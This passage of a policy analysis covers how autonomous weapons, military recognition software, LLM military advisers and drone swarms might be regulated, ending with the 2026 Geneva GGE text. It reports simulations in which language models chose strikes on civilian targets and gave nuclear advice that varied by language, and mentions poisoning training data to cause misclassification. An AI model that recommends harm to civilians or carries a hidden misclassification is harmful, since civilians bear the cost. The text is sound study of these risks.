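An army could record the settings for each mission and show them to its own lawyers or to a court. These records would be better evidence than an officer's memory of using judgement, but only if there were a limit to compare them with. The ICRC's proposal doesn't set a maximum number of square kilometres, hours or strikes. Article 36 thinks any numerical limit on strikes or force would be somewhat arbitrary because the weapons vary so much, and it prefers general principles for now. An investigator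 who found that a drone was allowed to search 400 square kilometres would therefore still have to argue about whether that was too much.

### Soldiers as targets

Some armies would like autonomous weapons that can attack people. Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* that it is reasonable to pursue weapons that can target enemy soldiers as well as objects and help a country's own forces survive. The ICRC reported in 2021 that sentry guns at some borders and bases could already pick out people by themselves. As far as it knew, a person still had to authorise each shot, but developers had offered versions that didn't require this.

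The ICRC wants governments to agree on a ban before armies come to depend on such weapons, as governments did with blinding lasers. It says that, apart from anti-personnel mines, armies use autonomous weapons against objects and not people. Armies would therefore give up less under a ban now than they would later, though this doesn't address the objection of an army that expects to need these weapons in its next war.

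Article 36 considered a compromise that would allow weapons to target people only where an army has effectively kept civilians out, such as inside a fenced zone. It thought the compromise had significant weaknesses. A fence may protect civilians, but it doesn't protect an enemy soldier who is wounded inside it or enters to surrender.

The ban would also allow an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank with a soldier inside, but not to target the same soldier on foot. A tank crew may want to surrender too, and a sensor tuned to tanks wouldn't detect that. Article 36 replies that it objects to encoding people as targets, not to every weapon that harms people. That distinction makes sense if the concern is dignity, but the ban still doesn't fully protect soldiers who are surrendering.

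### Whether existing law is enough

The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) treats regulating autonomous weapons as a matter of applying existing law. The ICRC accepts much of this argument. It says its recommendations are based on IHL, and that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already produce many of the limits it wants.

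However, each government conducts its own reviews, and governments disagree about what the law requires. SIPRI (2023) gives an example. An attacker must be able to direct a weapon at a "specific military objective", and some argue that a whole class of targets can count as one. On that reading, sending a drone to look for any tank of a certain model could meet the requirement. Others want the objective to be more specific. Article 36 has asked governments that consider existing law sufficient to say whether it allows, for example, a weapon whose target profile changes after launch.

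Even Cox, who opposes negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, doesn't think existing law is entirely adequate. The proportionality rule concerns the harm an attacker expects, not the harm that results. A commander who honestly and reasonably expected no false matches may have acted lawfully even if the drone destroys a bus. Cox concludes that if the main concern is the harm autonomous weapons actually cause, current ideas about accountability will have to change. A limit on area would reduce that harm whatever the commander expected.

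The ICRC thinks commanders can assess every possible strike before they activate a weapon, provided the limits are strict enough. Sari argues, however, that the duty to verify a target concerns the particular object the weapon will strike, so nobody can finish verifying it until the weapon has identified that object. The same applies to proportionality, which depends on what is near the target. If Sari is right, the machine does part of the verification, although the ICRC insists that people can't delegate legal judgements. Tight limits reduce the verification needed after launch, particularly over an empty stretch of sea, but can't eliminate it.

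### How far the limits still depend on human control

Supporters of these limits mostly see them as a way to achieve human control, though they look like an alternative to it because most would apply whether or not anyone was watching the weapon. In a joint study, SIPRI (2020) and the ICRC took human control as a possible basis for limits on autonomy. A year later the ICRC said that limits on area and duration should "enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) likewise describes limits on duration, area and scale as part of ensuring meaningful human control. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from this November, calls in its full title for states to preserve "meaningful human control".

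The limits can be justified without this argument. A smaller search area protects drivers from false matches even if the commander never thinks about those drivers, so a government that cared only about the number of civilian deaths could support the same rule.

The wording of the rule matters more. Article 36's proposal would require armies to restrict area and duration so that "a human commander can fulfil their legal obligations". An army could then let a drone search 400 square kilometres if it believed its commanders could make sound judgements about an area that large, and states would be back to arguing about how much control is enough. A treaty limit of four square kilometres and thirty minutes would avoid that argument. The figures would be arbitrary, but so is the four-kilogram minimum in the cluster munitions treaty, which an inspector can check by weighing.

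## A proposal to define the weapons by how their AI behaves

The argument for a small search area assumed a drone that mistakes one civilian vehicle in every thousand for a target, wherever it flies. But the error rate of real recognition software varies with the surroundings. The software might do well over the fields where its developers tested it and badly over a snowy town. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) call on governments to regulate this kind of failure directly.

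The proposal argues that labels such as "human-in-the-loop" and "fully autonomous" don't describe how systems behave. The same drone may wait for a person's approval on one mission and attack by itself on the next. Software that advises a commander may affect who is killed without firing a weapon.

### Two criteria

Their definition depends on machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. A military system would get extra scrutiny if it met both of these criteria:

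- it needs machine learning to work, and this brings risks specific to AI, such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or getting worse in unfamiliar surroundings
- the machine learning contributes to decisions or advice on using lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a person oversees it

For four very different systems, the criteria work out as follows:

| System | Needs machine learning | Contributes to the use of force | Covered |
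|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy homing on a radar signal | No | Yes | No |
| Naval mine with a simple magnetic fuse | No | Yes | No |
| Drone with learned image recognition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model advising a commander on attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A ban on weapons that select targets by themselves would reverse the result for every system here except the drone. Simmons-Edler and colleagues leave out the Harpy because they think its simple tracking makes it predictable and that existing rules already cover it. They deliberately include advisory software, and list Lavender and Project Maven among their examples of existing systems.

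The first criterion mostly concerns how developers made the software, although the proposal describes its criteria as behaviour-based. If a manufacturer replaced the mine's magnetic fuse with a neural network trained on recordings of ships, the definition would probably cover the mine, even if it sank the same ships as before. Machine learning is a proxy for unpredictable behaviour, much as the number of submunitions is a proxy for harm to civilians.

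The criteria are also hard to apply from public information. The list of examples includes the Orca, an American submarine drone, without mentioning any role for AI in choosing its targets.

### What they object to in other approaches

Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise three ways of thinking about military AI. Humanitarian campaigners demand meaningful human control, but have no way to measure what is "meaningful" when events move fast or many people share a decision. The Pentagon's standard of "appropriate" human judgement allows for testing and good design, but it also lacks a measure of how much judgement is enough. People worried about a future superhuman AI concentrate on systems that don't exist yet. Definitions that require full autonomy or superhuman learning exclude most of what armies already use.

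The proposal would keep the general principles but add tests that could show whether a system meets them. This would be better than asking only whether an operator was present. But singling out machine learning makes sense only if learned software fails in ways that need special attention.

### Recognition software in unfamiliar places

Engineers call software brittle if it works well in conditions like those in its training data but much worse in others. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detection software on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The footage showed people, cars and armoured vehicles, including T-72 tanks. It was not public, so the developers could not have trained their software on it.

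The researchers used average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards software for finding objects and penalises false detections. The best model scored 29.3, although it only had to tell people from vehicles, not tanks from cars. The researchers then retrained the models on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities. This raised the score of one model, YOLO11, from 13.3 to 18.8 on aerial images but lowered it from 26.7 to 10.6 on ground-level images.

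The experiment shows that training software for one setting can make it worse in another. But the scores don't show how well a fielded weapon would perform. An army would train its software on military images, as Liezenga and colleagues recommend, and some detections scored badly only because the software left a tank's gun barrel outside the box it drew.

An improvement measured in good conditions may also add little in bad ones. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on identifying 18 types of military vehicle. Retraining part of the model raised its accuracy on clear images from 55.6% to 88.0%. The researchers then simulated snow by covering increasing amounts of each image with small grey dots. On average across all levels of cover, the original model kept 54% of its clear-image accuracy and the retrained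 one kept 36%. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in simulated snow of about 30% before retraining and 32% after. Retraining therefore added 32 percentage points on clear images but fewer than two in simulated snow, although the snow average includes images that the dots covered almost completely.

False alarms can rise even more sharply. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), the share of detections that were wrong (the false discovery rate) on one set of heat-camera images was 3% when the software had trained on images from the same set and 76% when it had trained on other sets. A commander who relied on the first figure could greatly underestimate false alarms in the field.

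Choosing the software with the best test score doesn't solve this. *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of software that spots landmines, found that the ranking of the models changed in unfamiliar terrain and that larger models weren't consistently more robust. But Van Woerden and colleagues found that larger models were more robust to snow and rain, so size may help with some changes in conditions and not others.

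### Drift and opacity

Conditions can also change while a weapon is in service. When leaves fall or the enemy covers its vehicles with new netting, unchanged software makes more mistakes, which is one form of drift. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) discusses a remedy, monitoring software that checks whether new images differ from the training data. That is practical for a targeting system on a server, but a drone that flies without a link and destroys itself can't report what its camera saw. The recognition tests compared different conditions but didn't follow a weapon through months of use, so they are only indirect evidence of drift.

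Opacity makes these failures harder to predict. An engineer can read the rule in a simple fuse, but a neural network's rule is spread over millions of numbers. Researchers can partly work out what influenced an answer. Van Woerden and colleagues mapped the parts of an image that affected the model's choice. When simulated rain covered 20% of the picture, the influence began to spread from the vehicle to the background. Such a map can help explain a mistake, but can't guarantee that the model will recognise the next vehicle. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore put performance in realistic conditions ahead of explaining how a model works, which seems right for a weapon.

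### Language models as military advisers

In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) provide the most recent evidence on advisory software. Most of them work at Scale AI, which also builds planning software for the Pentagon. They gave twenty models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents, and asked for the analysis a military staff writes before it starts planning. Experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the answers.

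The best model got 62% of them right. The models met 58% of the positive requirements when a single document stated the answer, but only 33% when they had to infer it. About six in ten failures were omissions, which are hard for an officer to notice because nothing in the text is wrong. The study had no human-written analyses for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a staff would have done better.

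A content filter cut off all of Claude Fable 5.1's answers on one crisis mid-sentence, without any message that the model had refused. A commander would be unlikely to expect this kind of failure.

Models can also make worse decisions when intelligence reports are incomplete or contradictory. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts. Three of the nine also scored the responses, using checklists written by legal experts. The best model's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40% of the information, and to 0.48 when they replaced 40% with contradictory reports. Models tended to follow one report and ignore the contradiction. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

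In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models showed more restraint about nuclear launches when asked in Japanese or French than when asked in English. A human adviser who speaks several languages would presumably give the same advice in all of them.

### What tests and legal reviews can establish

Suppose an army wants to show that its drone mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a target. If the drone makes no mistakes on about 3,000 civilian vehicles, the army can be 95% confident that it meets the standard. If the drone makes one mistake, the army would need to test it on about 4,700. The result applies only to vehicles and conditions like those in the test, so the army would need to test a similar number in snow, and again in a city at night.

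The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) deals with some of these difficulties. It requires an independent set of test data, withheld from the developers, that includes examples unlike the training data. Testing must continue after the system enters service. Where relevant, testers must also consider the effects of compressing a model to fit a smaller computer. That precaution is sensible, because when Li and colleagues compressed a small Llama model, the share of its decisions that complied with the law fell from an already poor 31.0% to 7.5%.

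However, the manual as issued in December 2024 excludes generative AI, including the language models that give advice, because methods for testing it were not mature. The Department of Defense's testing office also acknowledges that many AI components are difficult to test comprehensively.

In a legal review, a state determines whether the law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires these reviews, and the campaign group Article 36 is named after it. The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol but conduct reviews under their own policies. Goussac and Liivoja (2026) argue in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that a review of an AI system should identify the conditions in which an army can use it lawfully, not just approve or reject it.

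Such a review depends on evidence, much of which manufacturers hold and may treat as a trade secret. Tests under normal conditions may also miss sabotage, such as tampering with the training data to make the model misclassify certain targets. Goussac and Liivoja point out that reviews apply existing law, so they can't determine how much human involvement the law ought to require.

### When an update makes a different weapon

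The protocol requires a review of a "new" weapon, but developers may retrain software every few weeks. The Pentagon's directive requires a new senior review after a "substantial" change. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that the directive doesn't define "substantial".

The amount of code that changes is a poor guide to how much a system's behaviour changes. Retraining YOLO11 left its design the same but more than halved its score on images taken from the ground. Replacing one language model with another can matter even more. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three older models play the same roles in simulated crises. Gemini 2.5 chose an average of 0.90 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Llama 3.1 chose 3.47. An army could switch from one to the other without changing the interface the officer uses.

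A better trigger for a new review would be a measured change in behaviour. After each update, testers would repeat the whole hidden test, including the conditions the update wasn't meant to affect. If errors rose above a set limit in any condition, the weapon would need to be reviewed again.

Testing software on stored images is quick, but field trials are slow, and an army at war will be tempted to skip them. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* observes that the pace of innovation in Ukraine already strains American review policy. The method also fails for a weapon that keeps learning after launch, because nobody has tested the version that carries out the attack.

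### The five policies

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose international standards for testing these systems, covering how well they work when conditions change and what failures appear after deployment. A voluntary consortium of governments would write the standards and keep revising them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues prefer this to a treaty because a treaty would be harder to update. Governments may have limited interest in the proposal, since the text they agreed in Geneva in September 2026 no longer contains earlier wording on predictability and reliability.

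The proposal would also ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, even with human oversight, and ban "AI generals" from giving orders to human soldiers. Governments would ban or tightly restrict the use of AI for nuclear advice.

The remaining policies are meant to protect civilian research. Governments would clarify when military use of civilian research makes a data centre, an AI model or even a researcher a lawful target. Universities and companies would disclose military funding and publish rules for keeping civilian and military research separate.

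The bans depend on what the AI is used for, not on how well it behaves. A nuclear launch system would be forbidden even if it passed every test. In defending the ban on AI generals, Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that command decisions should remain under "meaningful human control", the standard they criticise for being impossible to measure. They are probably right to want these bans, but their definition doesn't justify them.

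### Predictable weapons, secret tests and reliable killing

A landmine is predictable and still kills whoever steps on it. Brittleness isn't unique to machine learning, since the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 classified aircraft by criteria that people had set too broadly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues can reply that they want to add a rule for AI, not replace the rules on other weapons. But no treaty specifically limits the Harpy, and an extra burden on learned software could encourage manufacturers to avoid using it. A drone trained to tell tanks from buses would then face more scrutiny than one that attacks anything with a hot engine.

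Secrecy is a problem for any system of testing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think governments could agree on standards and each test their own weapons without revealing sensitive details. They also suggest that the consortium could verify compliance, but don't explain how it could do this without the test data. Governments have good reasons to keep those data secret, because developers who see the test images can train their systems for those images, and an enemy who learns that a drone fails in rain can attack when it rains.

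Goussac and Liivoja suggest that governments disclose how and when they review weapons, and against which standards, without necessarily publishing the results. This would help outsiders judge whether a government takes reviews seriously, but not whether a particular drone had passed or whether the drone at the front was running the version that passed.

Good test results also wouldn't satisfy people who object to the task itself. A drone that hunted individual soldiers without ever misidentifying one could pass every test that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose. Article 36 warns that AI-driven targeting may treat people "en masse as objects to be processed". Better software may strengthen that objection, because an army is more likely to use a system that works.

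Finally, "machine learning" may not last as a threshold. The Pentagon's manual counts models as simple as decision trees among those that AI systems may use, so a mine whose trigger setting came from a basic statistical analysis of ship recordings might qualify. If most new weapons come to use learned software in their sensors, the threshold will no longer separate unusual weapons from ordinary ones. The first criterion also requires risks specific to AI, which is meant to prevent this. But an army would often have to test a system to find out whether it has those risks, and the criterion is supposed to determine which systems need that testing. A more durable rule would require evidence of what sets a weapon off and how often its trigger is wrong where the army plans to use it, whether that trigger is a neural network or a magnetic fuse.

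## Drone swarms: proposals to regulate number and speed

A drone that attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 flights might pass a strict test, but an army that launched 10,000 of them should expect about ten such mistakes. Rules about a weapon's parts, its operator or its error rate don't limit how many weapons an army launches at once. Some critics think the main dangers are the number of weapons and how fast large groups of them could react to each other.

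### What makes a group of drones a swarm

The drones in a swarm exchange information and adjust to one another as they pursue a shared goal. If the enemy shoots one down, another can take over its task. In a light show, by contrast, a central computer directs every drone, and a lost drone leaves a gap. Shows with more than 3,000 drones were already becoming routine at corporate events, according to the World Economic Forum (2022). The drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 picked their own targets but were probably not a swarm either, because they transmitted nothing and so had no radio link to each other.

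Armies have tested swarms for a decade. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated 103 small Perdix drones that flew in formation and made decisions collectively, as Altmann and Sauer describe in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017).

China has recently publicised larger numbers. In January 2026 state television covered a test by the National University of Defense Technology, according to the Asia Society (2026). In the test, one soldier controlled more than 200 drones, which could divide tasks among themselves, NDTV reports. In March Chinese television showed the Atlas system, which launches 48 drones from one vehicle and can control 96 from another, according to the EurAsian Times (2026). Engineers from the state company CETC say that its 96 drones can work together to finish a mission with "zero signal", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s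 Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026).

These claims come from state media and a manufacturer, and a demonstration doesn't show how a swarm would cope with an enemy who jams and shoots at it. CETC's own research institute cautioned in September that "hundreds of drones flying together" may look impressive without being effective in combat (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*).

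Ukraine has the most combat experience with drone swarms. Fink and Westlake (2026), who help to develop such systems, report in *NATO Drones* that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 missions there since April 2024. The software suggests which drone is best placed to continue a mission, and an operator confirms the target. The figure counts every mission that used the software, and many may have involved little coordination between drones.

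Auterion, an American competitor, demonstrated a simpler arrangement on a farm in Maryland. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report, describes an operator marking five points on the image of an old British tank and pressing one button. Five quadcopters then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank with chalk bombs. Because the operator chose each drone's aiming point, this was closer to terminal guidance for five drones at once than to a swarm that divides targets among its drones.

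The Pentagon is buying the aircraft and the coordinating software separately. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that it plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a recent competition. Another programme is developing software that lets one operator direct a fleet of drones of different makes. *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the department had not published the results by 19 November.

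### Are large swarms weapons of mass destruction?

The best-known argument about numbers comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. A million Kalashnikov rifles can kill an enormous number of people only if a million soldiers carry them, and supporting those soldiers takes practically a whole state. Russell wrote in *Robots in war* (2016) that only a few people are needed to acquire and program a million autonomous weapons. He told Crowder (2017) that such weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

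Even without pilots, people still have to store, charge, transport and launch the drones. At 48 drones per launch vehicle, as in the Atlas system, a million drones would need nearly 21,000 vehicles.

In 2022 the World Economic Forum wrote that fully autonomous drones still had to be about 50 centimetres across, but that specialised chips could shrink them to a few centimetres, small enough for a million to fit in a shipping container. Choussat (2026) argues that few barriers to mass deployment remain. On this view, a group that wants to kill civilians indiscriminately doesn't have to wait for drones that can defeat a well-defended army.

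Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in unmanned systems, made the argument in more legal terms in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He would classify *armed, fully autonomous* drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction for two reasons. An attacker can always add more drones, so the harm can exceed any threshold for mass casualties, and the swarms can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. The reasons are connected because larger swarms are harder for people to control, which pushes their owners towards more autonomy.

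In *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a talk hosted by the terrorism research centre START, Kallenborn compared swarms with chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly small nuclear ones. But in the full study, Kallenborn concluded that swarms would probably make a poor strategic deterrent and might be more useful for assassination or for keeping an enemy out of an area.

The claim about thresholds proves less than it seems to, because an army can also exceed any threshold by firing more artillery shells. Autonomous swarms would be unusual in how few people they might need, so Kallenborn's argument depends on Russell's. Kallenborn also goes too far in calling these swarms "inherently" indiscriminate. Kallenborn grants that warships on the open sea are easier to identify than soldiers on land, and a group of Harpies hunting radars at sea might hit only military targets.

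Labeling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction would have some legal effect. The Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty restrict where governments may put such weapons but don't define them precisely, so both could apply to swarms. But few people expect swarms to be deployed on the seabed, and the stigma and tighter export controls would probably matter more. The label would cover only fully autonomous swarms, so a swarm of the same size would fall outside it if a person approved each target.

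### How approval limits the number of attacks

Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to judge each target. One operator would then need 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours without a break, to judge 1,000 targets. An army would need 17 operators to judge them all within ten minutes. One operator would need almost 116 days without sleep to judge a million targets.

A rule that a person must approve every target therefore also limits the scale of attacks, because it restores the human labour that Russell feared autonomy would remove. At a minute per target, one operator would need nearly 17 hours to approve 1,000 targets, and more careful judgement would take longer.

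But the limit disappears if one approval can cover many targets. The Pentagon's directive lets an operator select a "specific group" of targets, so a single decision could send a swarm against a formation of tanks. The limit also weakens if the operator barely looks at each target, since 1,000 approvals at one second each take less than 17 minutes.

Even a strict approval rule limits how fast each operator can approve attacks, but not the total rate, so it constrains a large army much less than a small group. An army with a thousand pilots can approve a thousand attacks in ten seconds. The small terrorist groups that worry Russell would be more constrained, but they are also the least likely to obey the rule. It could protect against them only by discouraging companies from making and selling weapons that work without approval.

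### Swarms that react to each other

Altmann and Sauer, a physicist and a political scientist, worry more about speed. They describe a crisis in which two countries deploy autonomous swarms close to each other. Each swarm has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, because the side that waits may lose its drones before it can use them. If the software on one side mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, its drones may fire. The other side's drones then respond to a real attack, and the two countries could be at war before either government knows about the mistake.

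Neither country can rule this out by testing, because the other's software is secret. Altmann and Sauer point to similar accidents in civilian life. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, high-speed trading helped cause a plunge in American share prices. Automatic "circuit breakers" suspended the trading, but no higher authority could do the same for countries in a crisis.

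During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems repeatedly gave false alarms of nuclear attack, once because someone had fed a training tape into the system. People sometimes kept these alarms from leading to escalation. Officers had time to check them because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Altmann and Sauer conclude that "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing".

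Altmann and Sauer's evidence for runaway escalation comes from financial markets, since no two autonomous swarms are known to have started a war. Such escalation also requires both sides to have swarms authorised to fire without human approval, and they accept that it wouldn't happen against an enemy with no autonomous weapons. People can escalate a crisis too, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when it shot down an airliner in 1988.

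Still, governments have reasons to give up the delay that human decisions add. In 2016 Bob Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said America would let machines make lethal decisions only when events moved too fast for humans to react, but might have to reconsider if a rival delegated more to machines.

An approval rule would slow a swarm down as well as limit its size, so it would also help prevent escalation. But ten seconds of an operator's attention is a weaker check than those of the Cold War. The operator would be judging whether an object was a lawful target, while the officers who received the false alarms had to judge whether a war had begun. A rule meant to prevent escalation would have to leave the judgement about war to someone senior enough to make it, with information from outside the swarm.

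### Caps on drones per operator

A treaty could cap the number of drones that one person may control. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a 2021 exercise at an American military training site in which one commander in a virtual-reality headset supervised about 100 air and ground robots. The commander chose tactics, such as surveying a building, while the software planned the robots' routes and could also choose which robots to use. Only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates of the commander's workload, based on sensor readings and a model of visual demands, indicated overload.

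However, the robots recognised "hostiles" and civilians by reading printed tags, so nobody had to decide from a blurred image whether a person was a fighter. Directing 100 robots, which one person can evidently do, is a different task from approving 100 attacks.

In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 volunteers short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour. Their accuracy hardly changed when the swarm grew slightly from one clip to the next, but it fell when the swarm grew by eight or more. An operator who copes with 20 drones might therefore struggle if ten of them arrived suddenly from a colleague whose equipment had failed. Hunt and colleagues also cite earlier research that found it impractical to set one manageable swarm size for every task and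 interface.

Any cap would therefore be arbitrary. It would also be harder to check than the limit on submunitions in a shell, because the number of drones assigned to an operator is a software setting. Inspectors could count the Pentagon's 60,000 drones without learning whether the Pentagon planned to give each operator five or 500.

A cap on attacks approved per minute would be easier to check, at least if armies adopted the sealed, time-stamped records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed for control consoles. A thousand orders from one console in a minute would be strong evidence that nobody had judged the targets individually. But the records would not reveal whether an operator who approved one attack every ten seconds was paying attention.

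Neither cap would affect an army that gave every drone its own pilot. UN human rights monitors have attributed hundreds of civilian deaths in Ukraine to short-range drones, most of them steered by pilots watching live video.

### Limits on size and payload

A treaty could instead ban armed drones below a certain size. If the smallest legal weapon were 50 centimetres across, a shipping container would hold a few thousand at most, rather than a million. Designers would build drones just above the limit, but those drones would still be too large to pack in greater numbers.

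Inspectors could check this limit without seeing any code. But small drones are ordinary consumer goods, and someone could add an explosive charge shortly before an attack. Inspectors would have to look for the charges and the fittings that hold them, which are much easier to hide than a fleet of launch vehicles.

The size limit would apply whether a pilot or software steered the drone. It would do little about the piloted drones that already kill people in Ukraine, because most of those are large enough to remain legal. A ban on anti-personnel warheads for all drones would cover them, but armies at war would be very reluctant to accept it. Kallenborn also mentions swarms carrying chemical weapons, which existing law prohibits in any number.

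### Keeping swarms away from nuclear forces

Altmann and Sauer discuss an agreement among the leading military powers to limit encounters between swarms and to forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. Small drones can't destroy a missile silo, but they could damage the antennas, sensors and air intakes that nuclear forces depend on. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate might feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons early. A government could also require confirmation from a separate source before an alarm from a swarm could lead to a nuclear launch.

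A rule about nuclear targets needs no numerical threshold, because even two drones at a missile base could cause panic. Nobody could inspect every drone's list of targets, but an attack on a base would be easy to detect.

Altmann and Sauer doubt that states with autonomous weapons would accept either restriction, because they would lose too much military capability. Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 illustrates the problem. It damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons but had been firing ordinary missiles at Ukrainian cities, and Ukraine would hardly have agreed not to attack them. President Zelensky said the attack used 117 drones and the same number of operators. A ban on *autonomous* attacks would have permitted it, even if it alarmed Russia. To prevent such alarm, the rule would have to protect nuclear forces from piloted drones as well.

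### Notifying exercises

Governments could also warn each other before large drone exercises, so that nobody mistakes practice for an attack. This would be much less demanding than a cap. China already shows its swarm tests on television, and the Pentagon has promised to publish the results of its software trials, so a warning a few weeks before an exercise would reveal little more. Kallenborn goes further and suggests that governments exchange information about safe operation and adopt controls that require an operator to prove their identity before a swarm can fire.

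Governments would have to choose a threshold for announcing exercises, perhaps 100 drones in the air at once. An arbitrary figure would do little harm, because a country could always announce smaller exercises too. Satellites or invited observers could spot a large unannounced exercise, but they couldn't see a rehearsal in a simulator. They also couldn't tell whether drones were coordinating or following a script, but this wouldn't matter if the rule applied to the number of aircraft, regardless of who or what was flying them. Such a rule would also cover massed piloted drones. It would work only in peacetime, because no army at war will announce its attacks.

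## The Geneva text of September 2026 and the decision that followed

Governments in Geneva discussed one numerical limit, a cap on how many attacks an autonomous weapon may make by itself. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), left it out of the revisions he suggested in August 2026. He was looking for wording that none of the convention's 128 parties would block. The ICRC and several governments asked him to restore the limit, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the final session. On 4 September the group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus.

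### Three years of drafting

In 2023 the parties had asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning the building blocks of an agreement that might or might not be binding. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch later told a preparatory meeting for the review conference that the group had spent 30 days in formal sessions since 2024. The group worked from a "rolling text" that he revised as governments commented. The UN's disarmament office lists six drafts and sets of suggestions between December 2025 and the final report (UNODA, 2026).

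When the last session opened on 31 August, Brazil spoke for 39 parties that thought the June draft was good enough to start negotiating from. They included Pakistan and four countries with large arms industries: France, Germany, Italy and Sweden. Algeria said much the same for the African parties. But the group needed consensus, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Turkey all wanted changes.

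The group was still working on the text on the evening of 4 September, when In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past midnight without changing its official date. The talks ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement later that day.

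### The definition in paragraph 25

Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The international lawyer Aurel Sari examines this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

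Diplomats call paragraph 25 a "characterization" rather than a definition because sub-paragraph (c) leaves governments free to change it later. Pakistan's delegate stressed that the paragraph does not prohibit or permit anything by itself, according to the United Nations transcript of 31 August. Other paragraphs do that, but they apply only to weapons that paragraph 25 covers, so governments argued over almost every word of it.

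**"Capable of".** China wanted the paragraph to cover only weapons *designed* to kill people, and India also preferred "designed to". Switzerland objected that this would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. In den Bosch was also wary. He said that an existing protocol uses similar wording but that it was not his favourite. India pointed out that the protocol on incendiary weapons actually says "primarily designed to", which had led to disputes.

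Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch read several understandings into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, one was that the definition depends on a system's capability and not on its purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore can't take a weapon out of the definition by saying it built the weapon for something else. However, a capability may exist only in software, and Gubrud and Altmann thought it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon has no autonomous option. A government accused of having such weapons would struggle to show that it doesn't.

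The earlier drafts had "lethal" in the name of the weapon but did not mention loss of life in the main sentence. Russia, the United States, India and South Korea asked to add it. Russia argued that the group's mandate concerns lethal weapons, not the destruction of infrastructure. Panama objected that a civilian might lose a limb in an attack without dying, and asked whether the weapon would then fall outside the text.

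The compromise puts death in the main sentence of the definition but keeps sub-paragraph (b), under which a weapon still meets the definition when someone uses it only to injure people or destroy objects. A Harpy drone that destroys an unattended radar is therefore covered, since it could also kill a radar's crew.

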